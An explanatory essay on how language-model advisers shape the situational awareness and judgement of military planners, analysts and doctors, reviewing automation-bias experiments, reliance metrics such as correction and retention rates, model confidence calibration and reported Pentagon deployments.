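# How language-model advice affects human judgement and situational awareness in high-stakes decisions, and how to measure it

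## What a language-model adviser is and where it now advises

A language-model adviser is a system built on a large language model that answers questions, summarises material or recommends a course of action in prose, while a person makes the decision. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are all built on such models. Military planners, intelligence analysts and doctors now consult these systems before high-stakes decisions, where a mistake can kill people, take away their freedom or start a war, and is hard to reverse. The advice's effect on these people depends a good deal on how the software produces it and which parts of their work it takes over.

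### How the advice comes about

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes, from the question and whatever part of the answer already exists, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer w₁, w₂, …, wₙ to a question q is therefore a product:

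P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and it picks less likely ones more often as the temperature rises.

Suppose an official asks whether to evacuate a town, and after the words "The town should" the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "evacuate", 0.3 to "wait" and 0.1 to "prepare". Two officials who ask the same question get the same word with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so slightly more often than not they start from different advice. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the reasons after "wait" will mostly be reasons for waiting.

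Many current systems write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This often improves the answer, but the model generates the reasoning by the same kind of sampling as the answer. Many systems also search documents or the web and add what they find to the model's input. An answer can then use a report published that morning, but it can also rely on the wrong report.

The sampling step that picks a model's words does not check whether the resulting sentence is true, so false statements come out with the same grammar and even tone as true ones. People tend to hesitate or become vague when they don't know enough about a subject, and listeners use that as a cue, but a model's prose usually stays fluent whether or not it is correct. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes the output of such systems as "convincing but not always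 correct". The model's internal probabilities carry some information about whether an answer is right, but the user normally sees only the text.

### What differs from an alarm or a risk score

Computers advised people in dangerous work long before they could generate text. Earlier aids include alarms, classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that label a shape in a satellite image as a tank, and risk scores that put a patient's chance of sepsis at, for example, 80 per cent. People over-rely on these aids too, which psychologists call automation bias, but each aid provides only one small output, and the person has to find out the rest.

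A language-model adviser also does much of the work that an alarm leaves to the person. It selects and summarises the evidence, and an analyst who gets one page in place of two hundred reports cannot tell from that page what the model left out. It frames the options, so a commander who asks for courses of action and receives three may never think of a fourth. It also answers follow-up questions, which an alarm cannot do. This is a real gain, but the answers come from the same source as the claim in doubt.

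A language-model adviser also gives reasons for its advice. An operator who hears an alarm has to examine the situation to work out what triggered it, but a ready-made explanation makes that examination seem unnecessary. According to a commentary on military staffs in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reviewing a polished recommendation is a different mental task from building one, and weak assumptions may become harder to spot as models improve and their output becomes more coherent.

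The fifth difference, the lack of a fixed error rate, is probably the hardest to repair. Suppose a river alarm sounds on 90 per cent of the nights when the river floods and on 5 per cent of the nights when it does not, and the river floods on 2 nights in 100. Over 1,000 nights the alarm sounds 18 times for a flood and 49 times for nothing, so about 27 per cent of its warnings are true. A town that knows this can decide in advance how to respond to a warning, perhaps by sending someone to the levee but not waking everybody. The town can't do the same calculation for an adviser that answers "Is the north bridge open?" at one moment and "Will the levee hold until morning?" at the next. Testers can measure the adviser's share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, but a good score on medical exam questions is very little evidence that it will be right about bridges.

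The contrast has limits, because even a narrow aid keeps its error rate only under the conditions of the test. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI systems for military decisions, notes that models which had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Its example of a narrow aid is a tool that uses an image to determine what ground an observer, such as a sniper, can and cannot see. Its broadest example is an all-purpose "battle buddy", shown in early demonstrations, that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about countries, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands to uncrewed vehicles.

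Probasco and her co-authors do not object in principle to language models in decision support, but they worry that operators who talk to such a system in ordinary language will use it for tasks nobody has validated it for. Some of those tasks have no answer to find. For example, a model can produce a confident paragraph about where the enemy will move next, even though that is partly random, like a coin toss, and more data will not remove the uncertainty.

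Developers can also narrow the scope of a language model. The US Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated set of approved procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Recruiters ask it which waiver an applicant needs and how to process that waiver. Errors are much easier to count when the questions are all of one kind and the answers are in a known rulebook.

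### Awareness, deliberation and judgement

Situational awareness is perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. Researchers score it against ground truth, which is what is known to be true of the situation.

Deliberation is the reasoning a person does before a decision: searching for information, forming alternatives, and weighing and checking them. A right answer doesn't prove that the person did any of this.

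Judgement is the decision maker's assessment of what is true and what to do. An assessment can be more or less accurate, and the decision maker's confidence in it may not match its accuracy.

When a decision proceeds in order, a person receives evidence, builds a picture of the situation from it, reasons about what could be done, reaches a judgement and decides. An alarm enters this sequence near the start and a risk score a little later. A language-model adviser can enter at any point, and it can supply the judgement to somebody who has gone through none of the earlier steps.

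In an invented case, the emergency coordinator of a river town asks an adviser at two in the morning whether to evacuate the east bank. The adviser recommends evacuation, saying that the dam upstream is releasing water and the levee will overflow by dawn. The release actually ended at midnight and the river is falling, but the slope above the east bank has begun to slide. Two residents have phoned in about cracks in the ground, and the adviser's summary omits their calls. The coordinator orders the evacuation, which is the right decision because people who stayed would have died. But she is wrong about what the danger is, where it will strike and when. Because she expects a flood, she sends the buses along the hill road, which is the furthest from the water but runs directly under the sliding slope.

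A researcher who recorded only "evacuate" or "stay" would score the coordinator's decision as correct. Asking her to name the hazard would reveal that she did not know the situation she was deciding about. How much she deliberated is a separate question. She may have accepted the recommendation in ten seconds or spent half an hour comparing routes and shelters, relying on a summary that left out the two calls. Errors can also occur later, since a coordinator who knew all about the slope might still misjudge its speed and wait too long.

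### Where such advisers are in use

An official release, or a named official speaking on the record, can confirm that an organisation uses an adviser. Press accounts based on unnamed sources are weaker evidence, and much of the public information about the most serious uses comes from such accounts.

Clinical consultation is the use most scattered across different services. A doctor types in a patient's history, findings and test results and asks for possible diagnoses, the next test to order or the dose of a drug. Some doctors use a service made for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, which cites medical journals in its answers, and others use a general chatbot. There is no single count of users because doctors don't all use the same service.

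GenAI.mil is a Pentagon portal that offers commercial language models to the roughly three million people who work for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and use AI every day. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, by Lopez for the department's own news service, quotes his message that AI "should be your teammate". The portal passed a million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The department's AI office, CDAO (2026), put the figure at over 1.6 million in June, when it moved a search tool for policy documents onto the portal.

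On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government to the GenAI.mil portal. Fortune (2026) reported that 1.7 million people in total had used the portal by then. By late September a senior official was claiming more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

These figures confirm that a very large number of people have access to the models. They are much weaker evidence that people get advice on high-stakes decisions, since a clerk filling in a travel form counts the same as an officer asking whether a plan will work. On this portal, all three models are cleared only for information up to the sensitive but unclassified level. Within that limit, the department lists planning and policy among the purposes of ChatGPT Mil, along with logistics and administration.

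Lopez suggests that three models give users the chance of a "first, second and third opinion", but agreement among the models may be weaker evidence than agreement among three doctors who examined a patient separately. The models learned from overlapping text, and a fact missing from the user's question is missing for all three. Joseph Larson, OpenAI's head of government sales, said that the company pairs the tool with safeguards and "meaningful human judgment" in high-stakes decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. This is a vendor's commitment, so evidence of how users actually exercise judgment has to come from other sources.

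A few officers have described their own use of chatbots. Maj. Gen. Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told a convention that "Chat and I are really close lately". Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), an opinion piece by a retired Army pilot, recounts that he used the chatbot for personal decisions and encouraged his subordinates to do the same.

Other people receive a model's work without asking for it. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that his team had built an agent for spot reports for the White House's World Cup task force. Spot reports are short first accounts of an event. According to MeriTalk, the agent cut the time per report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Officials who read such a report base their situational awareness on it, regardless of their opinion of chatbots.

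The Maven Smart System is used closer to combat. Palantir, its main software contractor, combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface where users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a report on remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding, in a memorandum of 9 March 2026 that DefenseScoop (2026) obtained. An agreement of 1 October opened the system to every Marine Corps command.

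Terrill (2026) adds in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application. He also cites officials as saying that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day and was used to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. Those figures cover the whole platform, including drone video and satellite imagery, so they do not measure how often anyone took advice from a language model. There is little evidence on that question. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told them his service would not use Anthropic's Claude models in Maven, which implies that the models had been an option.

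Maven was originally intended for intelligence work, and vendors have been trying to sell to analysts for years. Probasco and colleagues list Donovan, a chatbot that Scale AI makes and offers to adapt to classified data. They also describe REASON, a US intelligence community research programme that aims to improve analysts' arguments by challenging their conclusions, leaving the first judgement to the analysts.

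The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to an account in War on the Rocks, it appears to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and, within seconds, turn what it finds into options for commanders to choose from, while people still select the targets.

Claude's reported military use goes well beyond what officials have confirmed. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that planners used Anthropic's tools for the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and that planners in the Middle East were still using them after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" (Vincent,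 2026). Officials have in effect confirmed that classified work ran on Anthropic's models, because *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they described moving all of it elsewhere by that month. This doesn't confirm that the models helped plan a raid, since classified work also includes tasks such as translation.

Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how these tools affect their users. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat settings blamed the pace and urgency of the rollout for this. An Anthropic official said that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using it.

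## Reliance: following advice too much, too little or well

Psychologists use the term reliance for doing what an adviser recommends. An easy way to start measuring an adviser's effect is to count how often people do this, but the count is hard to interpret because following advice helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know what the person thought before the advice, what the adviser recommended, what the person decided and what was true.

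### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the adviser, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance is acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank customer who doubts the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Conversely, an officer may trust a chatbot but overrule it about a bridge she crossed that morning.

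Researchers have often used trust questionnaires instead of observing what people do, because questionnaires cost less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they would rely on the system did follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The questionnaire can't show whether they followed the right advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and argue that researchers should measure appropriate reliance by behaviour and keep it separate from trust. Twenty of those experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to doctors or officers.

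### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An adviser's recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion, if it is a habit) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (automation bias, error of commission) | Correct rejection |

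Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. The table leaves out omissions because they involve no advice to follow or reject. The coordinator in the river town made both kinds of error. She planned for a flood because of the adviser's wrong advice, and she missed the landslide because its summary left out the two phone calls.

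Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

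Following wrong advice once doesn't prove that a person is biased. Suppose an adviser is right 99 times in 100 on a task where a person alone is right half the time. Someone who always follows the adviser will act on wrong advice once in a hundred cases, but she can't do better unless she can recognise when the advice is wrong. Some researchers would call her reliance appropriate because it gives the best average result. Others would judge each case separately and count following the wrong advice as an error. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 experiments under three views of appropriate reliance, and no view covered more than ten of them.

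Schemmer and colleagues distinguish an adviser's random errors, which nobody can predict, from its systematic errors, which a person can detect by learning the pattern or noticing that something is wrong. It seems fair to blame a person for following wrong advice only if evidence available to her showed that it was wrong.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the adviser:

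weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a planner estimates that 400 people need evacuating, receives advice that the number is 600, and settles on 450. The weight of advice is the change in the planner's estimate divided by the gap between the advice and the initial estimate, which here is 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the planner adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero.

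The weight of advice doesn't show whether the planner's revision made his estimate more accurate. If 550 people need evacuating, he has cut his error from 150 to 100. If 380 do, he has increased it from 20 to 70. His weight of advice is 0.25 in both cases.

If the planner's and adviser's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the planner minimises his expected squared error by moving a fraction s² / (s² + a²) of the way from his own estimate to the adviser's, where s and a are the standard deviations of the planner's and adviser's errors. This fraction is the weight he gives the advice. If s is 100 and a is 50, the best weight is 10,000/12,500, or 0.8, so a planner who gives the advice a weight of 0.25 relies on it far too little. If a is 200 instead, the best weight is 0.2, and 0.25 is about right. A language-model adviser has no fixed error rate, so the planner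 rarely knows which case applies.

### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

Many urgent questions have no number for an answer. The aircraft is hostile or it isn't. For such decisions Schemmer and colleagues ask the person for a first answer, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. They set aside every case in which the advice agrees with the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the adviser or on herself. Two rates describe the remaining cases:

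correction rate = cases in which a wrong first answer met right advice and the person changed to the right answer / all cases in which a wrong first answer met right advice

retention rate = cases in which a right first answer met wrong advice and the person kept the right answer / all cases in which a right first answer met wrong advice

Their own names for these are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

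For example, an analyst might sort 100 photographs of vehicles into missile launchers and lorries. She is right about 70 of them on her own, and her adviser is right about 80. They disagree on 38 photographs; the adviser is right about 24 of these and she is right about 14. She accepts the adviser's correction in 18 of the 24 cases, a correction rate of 75 per cent. She keeps her own right answer in 7 of the 14, a retention rate of 50 per cent. Both were right about another 56 photographs, so she finishes with 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 right answers.

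A cruder measure would count how often her final decision matched correct advice, which is 74 times out of 80, or 92.5 per cent. This overstates how well she used the adviser, because in 56 of those 74 cases the advice only confirmed what she had already decided.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person with advice does better than either the person or the adviser alone. The analyst passes this test, since 81 is more than 80. But she gave up half of the right answers that the adviser challenged. If several of those were launchers that she relabelled as lorries, her commander would probably be unhappy with the result. This is a reason to report both rates rather than a single verdict.

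In their own experiment, the researchers asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI adviser was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants who saw only the verdict had a correction rate of 29.6 per cent and a retention rate of 71.9 per cent. They therefore gave way to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as they gave way to right advice, so I would not take the high retention rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, although the researchers do.

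 They changed their minds about equally often whether the adviser was right or wrong.

Other participants also saw the words that had counted most in the AI's verdict. Their correction rate was 38.9 per cent, and its difference from the other group's rate was of borderline statistical significance. Their retention rate, 69.5 per cent, was about the same as the other group's. Average trust scores hardly differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

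Explanations can also move the rates of correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples corrected more of their wrong answers than people who saw only the features behind the AI's verdict. They also kept fewer of their right answers than people who got no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points. In a single reliance score, the gain and the loss could have cancelled out.

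Explanations in ordinary language are closest to what a language-model adviser provides. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of trials without such explanations and in 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose overall, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the study found no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

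### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested reliance on advice in a military task with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In each of the ten timed rounds, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer.

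The researchers randomised whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are somewhat averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge over-rely on them, and people with a lot of knowledge come closer to the right balance.

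The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because changing an answer can be either a mistake or a correction. An analysis in the paper's appendix is more useful. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes in the right direction rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country data who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

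The main analysis uses only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice themselves by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent and civilians in 45.1 per cent.

### What the percentages are percentages of

A regression in the same paper estimates the probability of following wrong advice at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These figures are about twice those above, mostly because the denominators differ. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all easy trials with AI advice (20 out of 516 for cadets and 143 out of 1,592 for civilians). The advice was right in about half of those trials, whereas the regression covers only trials with wrong advice. Halving the denominators gives 7.8 per cent for cadets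 (20 out of 258) and 18.0 per cent for civilians (143 out of 796), close to the regression's figures. The regression also adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice accuracy, age and sex.

The relevant figures for how likely a person is to follow wrong advice are therefore 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The two intervals do not overlap.

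Neither pair of figures is a retention rate, meaning the share of right first answers that people kept after wrong advice, because a person whose first answer was already wrong cannot be misled by wrong advice that agrees with it. The paper does not give the number of right first answers that met wrong advice, but it can be roughly estimated from practice scores. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and civilians in 52 per cent, which is barely above chance. If each group did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, cadets gave up about 20 of 199 right answers, or 10 per cent, and civilians about 143 of 414, or 35 per cent. The true figures probably differ, since the practice rounds had no time limit. But the estimate suggests that the cadets' advantage in resisting wrong advice is, if anything, larger than the published percentages show.

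The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem, because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting right advice. On the same rough assumption, about 199 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" and 414 of the civilians' 718 would be cases of this kind. The remaining rejections would make up about half of the trials in which right advice contradicted a cadet, and about four-fifths of those in which it contradicted a civilian. These estimates are too crude to establish that cadets are less averse to algorithms, but they do show that the nearly equal percentages are poor evidence that the two groups are equally averse.

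### How far the West Point result reaches

The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time most students were familiar with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably not changed much either. Their reply is plausible for the task, but less so for attitudes to AI among people in their early twenties. The cadets also all attended one American academy and were 72 per cent male, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and were 43 per cent male.

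The gap in practice accuracy matters most, because people who can do a task have less reason to take advice about it. In the nine-country study, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong. The West Point regression adjusts for practice accuracy and still finds a difference between the groups. But a score out of five measures skill only roughly, so some of the cadets' resistance to wrong advice may come from being better at recognising aircraft.

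The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians (14 per cent of advised rounds against 23 per cent), even though they scored slightly higher on the trust index (0.61 against 0.59). Distrust of AI therefore does not explain their resistance to advice. However, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the civilians.

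Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The habit is sensible, but it could not have helped in this experiment, because the researchers randomised the correctness of the advice separately from the description.

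The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to revise their answer when no advice came. The advice was a single line stating that the aircraft was friendly or hostile, with no reasons, summary of evidence or answers to questions. The experiment therefore measured reliance on a label, and its result may not carry over to an adviser that gives reasons in prose.

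### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

In August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The test included wrong AI labels, and they reported it in the Australian Army Journal article *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Although this testing had already taken place, Kahn and colleagues describe their own results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

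Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person appeared, carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, and others had labels that imitated the output of an AI object-recognition system. The labels were sometimes wrong.

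The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the correct decision, but the object the person was carrying often did. In one series of clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle. They seem to have relied more on what they saw than on the labels.

The labels may still have had an effect, because estimates from 81 people are rather imprecise. In one setting, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.44 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.39, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.3 to 1.2. Correct labels could therefore have done anything from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them, compared with the average across the label conditions.

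The researchers had also told the trainees that the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that this warning may have led some trainees to ignore the labels altogether. If so, those trainees weren't misled by the wrong labels, but they also got no help from the right ones.

### Why the fear of over-reliance survives these results

In a third military task, people deferred to advice far more often. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated drone operation with 135 participants. Each participant saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer at random.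 The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. These figures are enough to calculate the retention and correction rates. In 100 disagreements, about 72 first answers were right and 28 were wrong. For 58 reversals to leave 54 right answers, participants must have abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. They therefore kept about 47 per cent of their right answers (the retention rate) and corrected about 71 per cent of their wrong ones (the correction rate).

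UC Merced's *Study*, a summary from the university where most of the team worked, reports that final choices were right only about 50 per cent of the time. That figure fits the trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. In the other half of the trials, the robot agreed and participants almost never changed their answer, so accuracy over all trials would have been about 63 per cent.

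The large difference in results is better explained by whether participants could look at the evidence again than by the warning in the Australian experiment. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished, whereas the Australian trainees could see the rifle and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The warning cannot fully explain the difference, because Holbrook's robot also described itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. His participants who reversed their answers had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs. Confidence among those who reversed was still about 48 afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced.

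The aircraft experiments give this explanation only modest support. When Horowitz and Kahn hid more of the aircraft and shortened the time limit, people switched after AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often. The talking robot, with its gestures and facial expressions, may explain part of the remaining difference, although having the robot in the room rather than on a screen had no detectable effect.

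A staff officer who reads a language model's summary of two hundred reports is probably closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. The reports still exist, but she has not read them and may not have time to. She may also have no first answer to defend. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to give an answer before they saw the advice, while people who use a chatbot often ask it before they have formed a view. Retention rate is undefined for people who have no first answer to keep, so the concern becomes whether they adopt the chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

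People may also be less careful when an adviser is usually right. In the experiments with cadets, civilians and hotel reviews, about half of the advice was wrong, but an adviser in real use would be right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Clinical trials that give doctors wrong advice from a language model are closer to the situation people worry about.

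Low rates of over-reliance can still do a lot of damage when many people use the same system. At the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, people would act on about 83 of every 1,000 wrong recommendations.

### Training as a remedy

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain their result. All West Point cadets study military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them to work with AI.

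The experiment did not test this explanation. It had no group of untrained cadets, and people who get into West Point and choose a military career differ from other students before their first lesson. The regression does not support the explanation either, since AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group membership. The cadets were harder to mislead, but the reason could be their training, their skill at the task, their motivation or the year in which they answered.

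A proper test would assign the training at random and then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. It would need both kinds because a course that only made officers suspicious would raise their retention rate but lower their correction rate. They would ignore a correct warning about an airliner as readily as a false one about a bomber. Useful training would raise at least one of the rates without lowering the other.

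## How wording, stated confidence and agreement change what people believe

People who can't check the facts behind a model's advice have to judge it by how sure it sounds, how it words the risks, whether it agrees with them and what reasons it gives. Researchers have varied all of these, but some experiments test only the models, and others have one language model play the decision maker who reads another model's advice. These two kinds of experiment provide only suggestive evidence of how wording affects human readers.

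### How sure the adviser sounds

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. A forecaster who says "80 per cent" a hundred times is well calibrated if about eighty of those forecasts come true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, but only 79 per cent of their answers were right. This overconfidence grew on harder questions, because confidence fell less than accuracy did. Users probably most need a reliable confidence figure on those harder questions, but that is where the stated figure is least reliable.

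Comparing two averages can hide errors that cancel out. Researchers therefore often sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|)

Suppose an adviser claims 90 per cent confidence on 60 questions and gets 45 right (75 per cent), then claims 50 per cent confidence on another 40 and gets 26 right (65 per cent). Its expected calibration error is 0.15, because its confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and 15 points too low in the second. These errors mostly cancel in the overall averages (74 per cent confidence and 71 per cent accuracy), which make the adviser look better calibrated than it is.

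An adviser can be well calibrated without helping the user tell which answers to doubt. In this example, an adviser that claimed 71 per cent confidence on every question would have no calibration error. A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the adviser gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

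Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied both measures to models and to the people reading their answers. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right from its text alone. The researchers also had the model's internal probability for each answer.

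With the models' ordinary explanations, the internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The readers' estimates had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60, so most of the information the probabilities contained about which answers were doubtful did not reach readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

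That overestimate may differ in size in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover low and high model confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. A person used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on such a set. This is less of a problem for the AUC result, which depends on how people rank the answers rather than how high they rate them overall. The models are also old now, and users have had more practice since.

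In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation that followed. Readers gave lower ratings to less certain answers and higher ratings to longer ones, although the extra length did not help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words.

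The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers were better calibrated in these cases and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate, because they had no better answer to give when they doubted the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model would have been right 39 per cent of the time. Accurate statements of uncertainty should be more useful to people who can get more information, such as a doctor who can order another test or an official who can send someone to check a levee.

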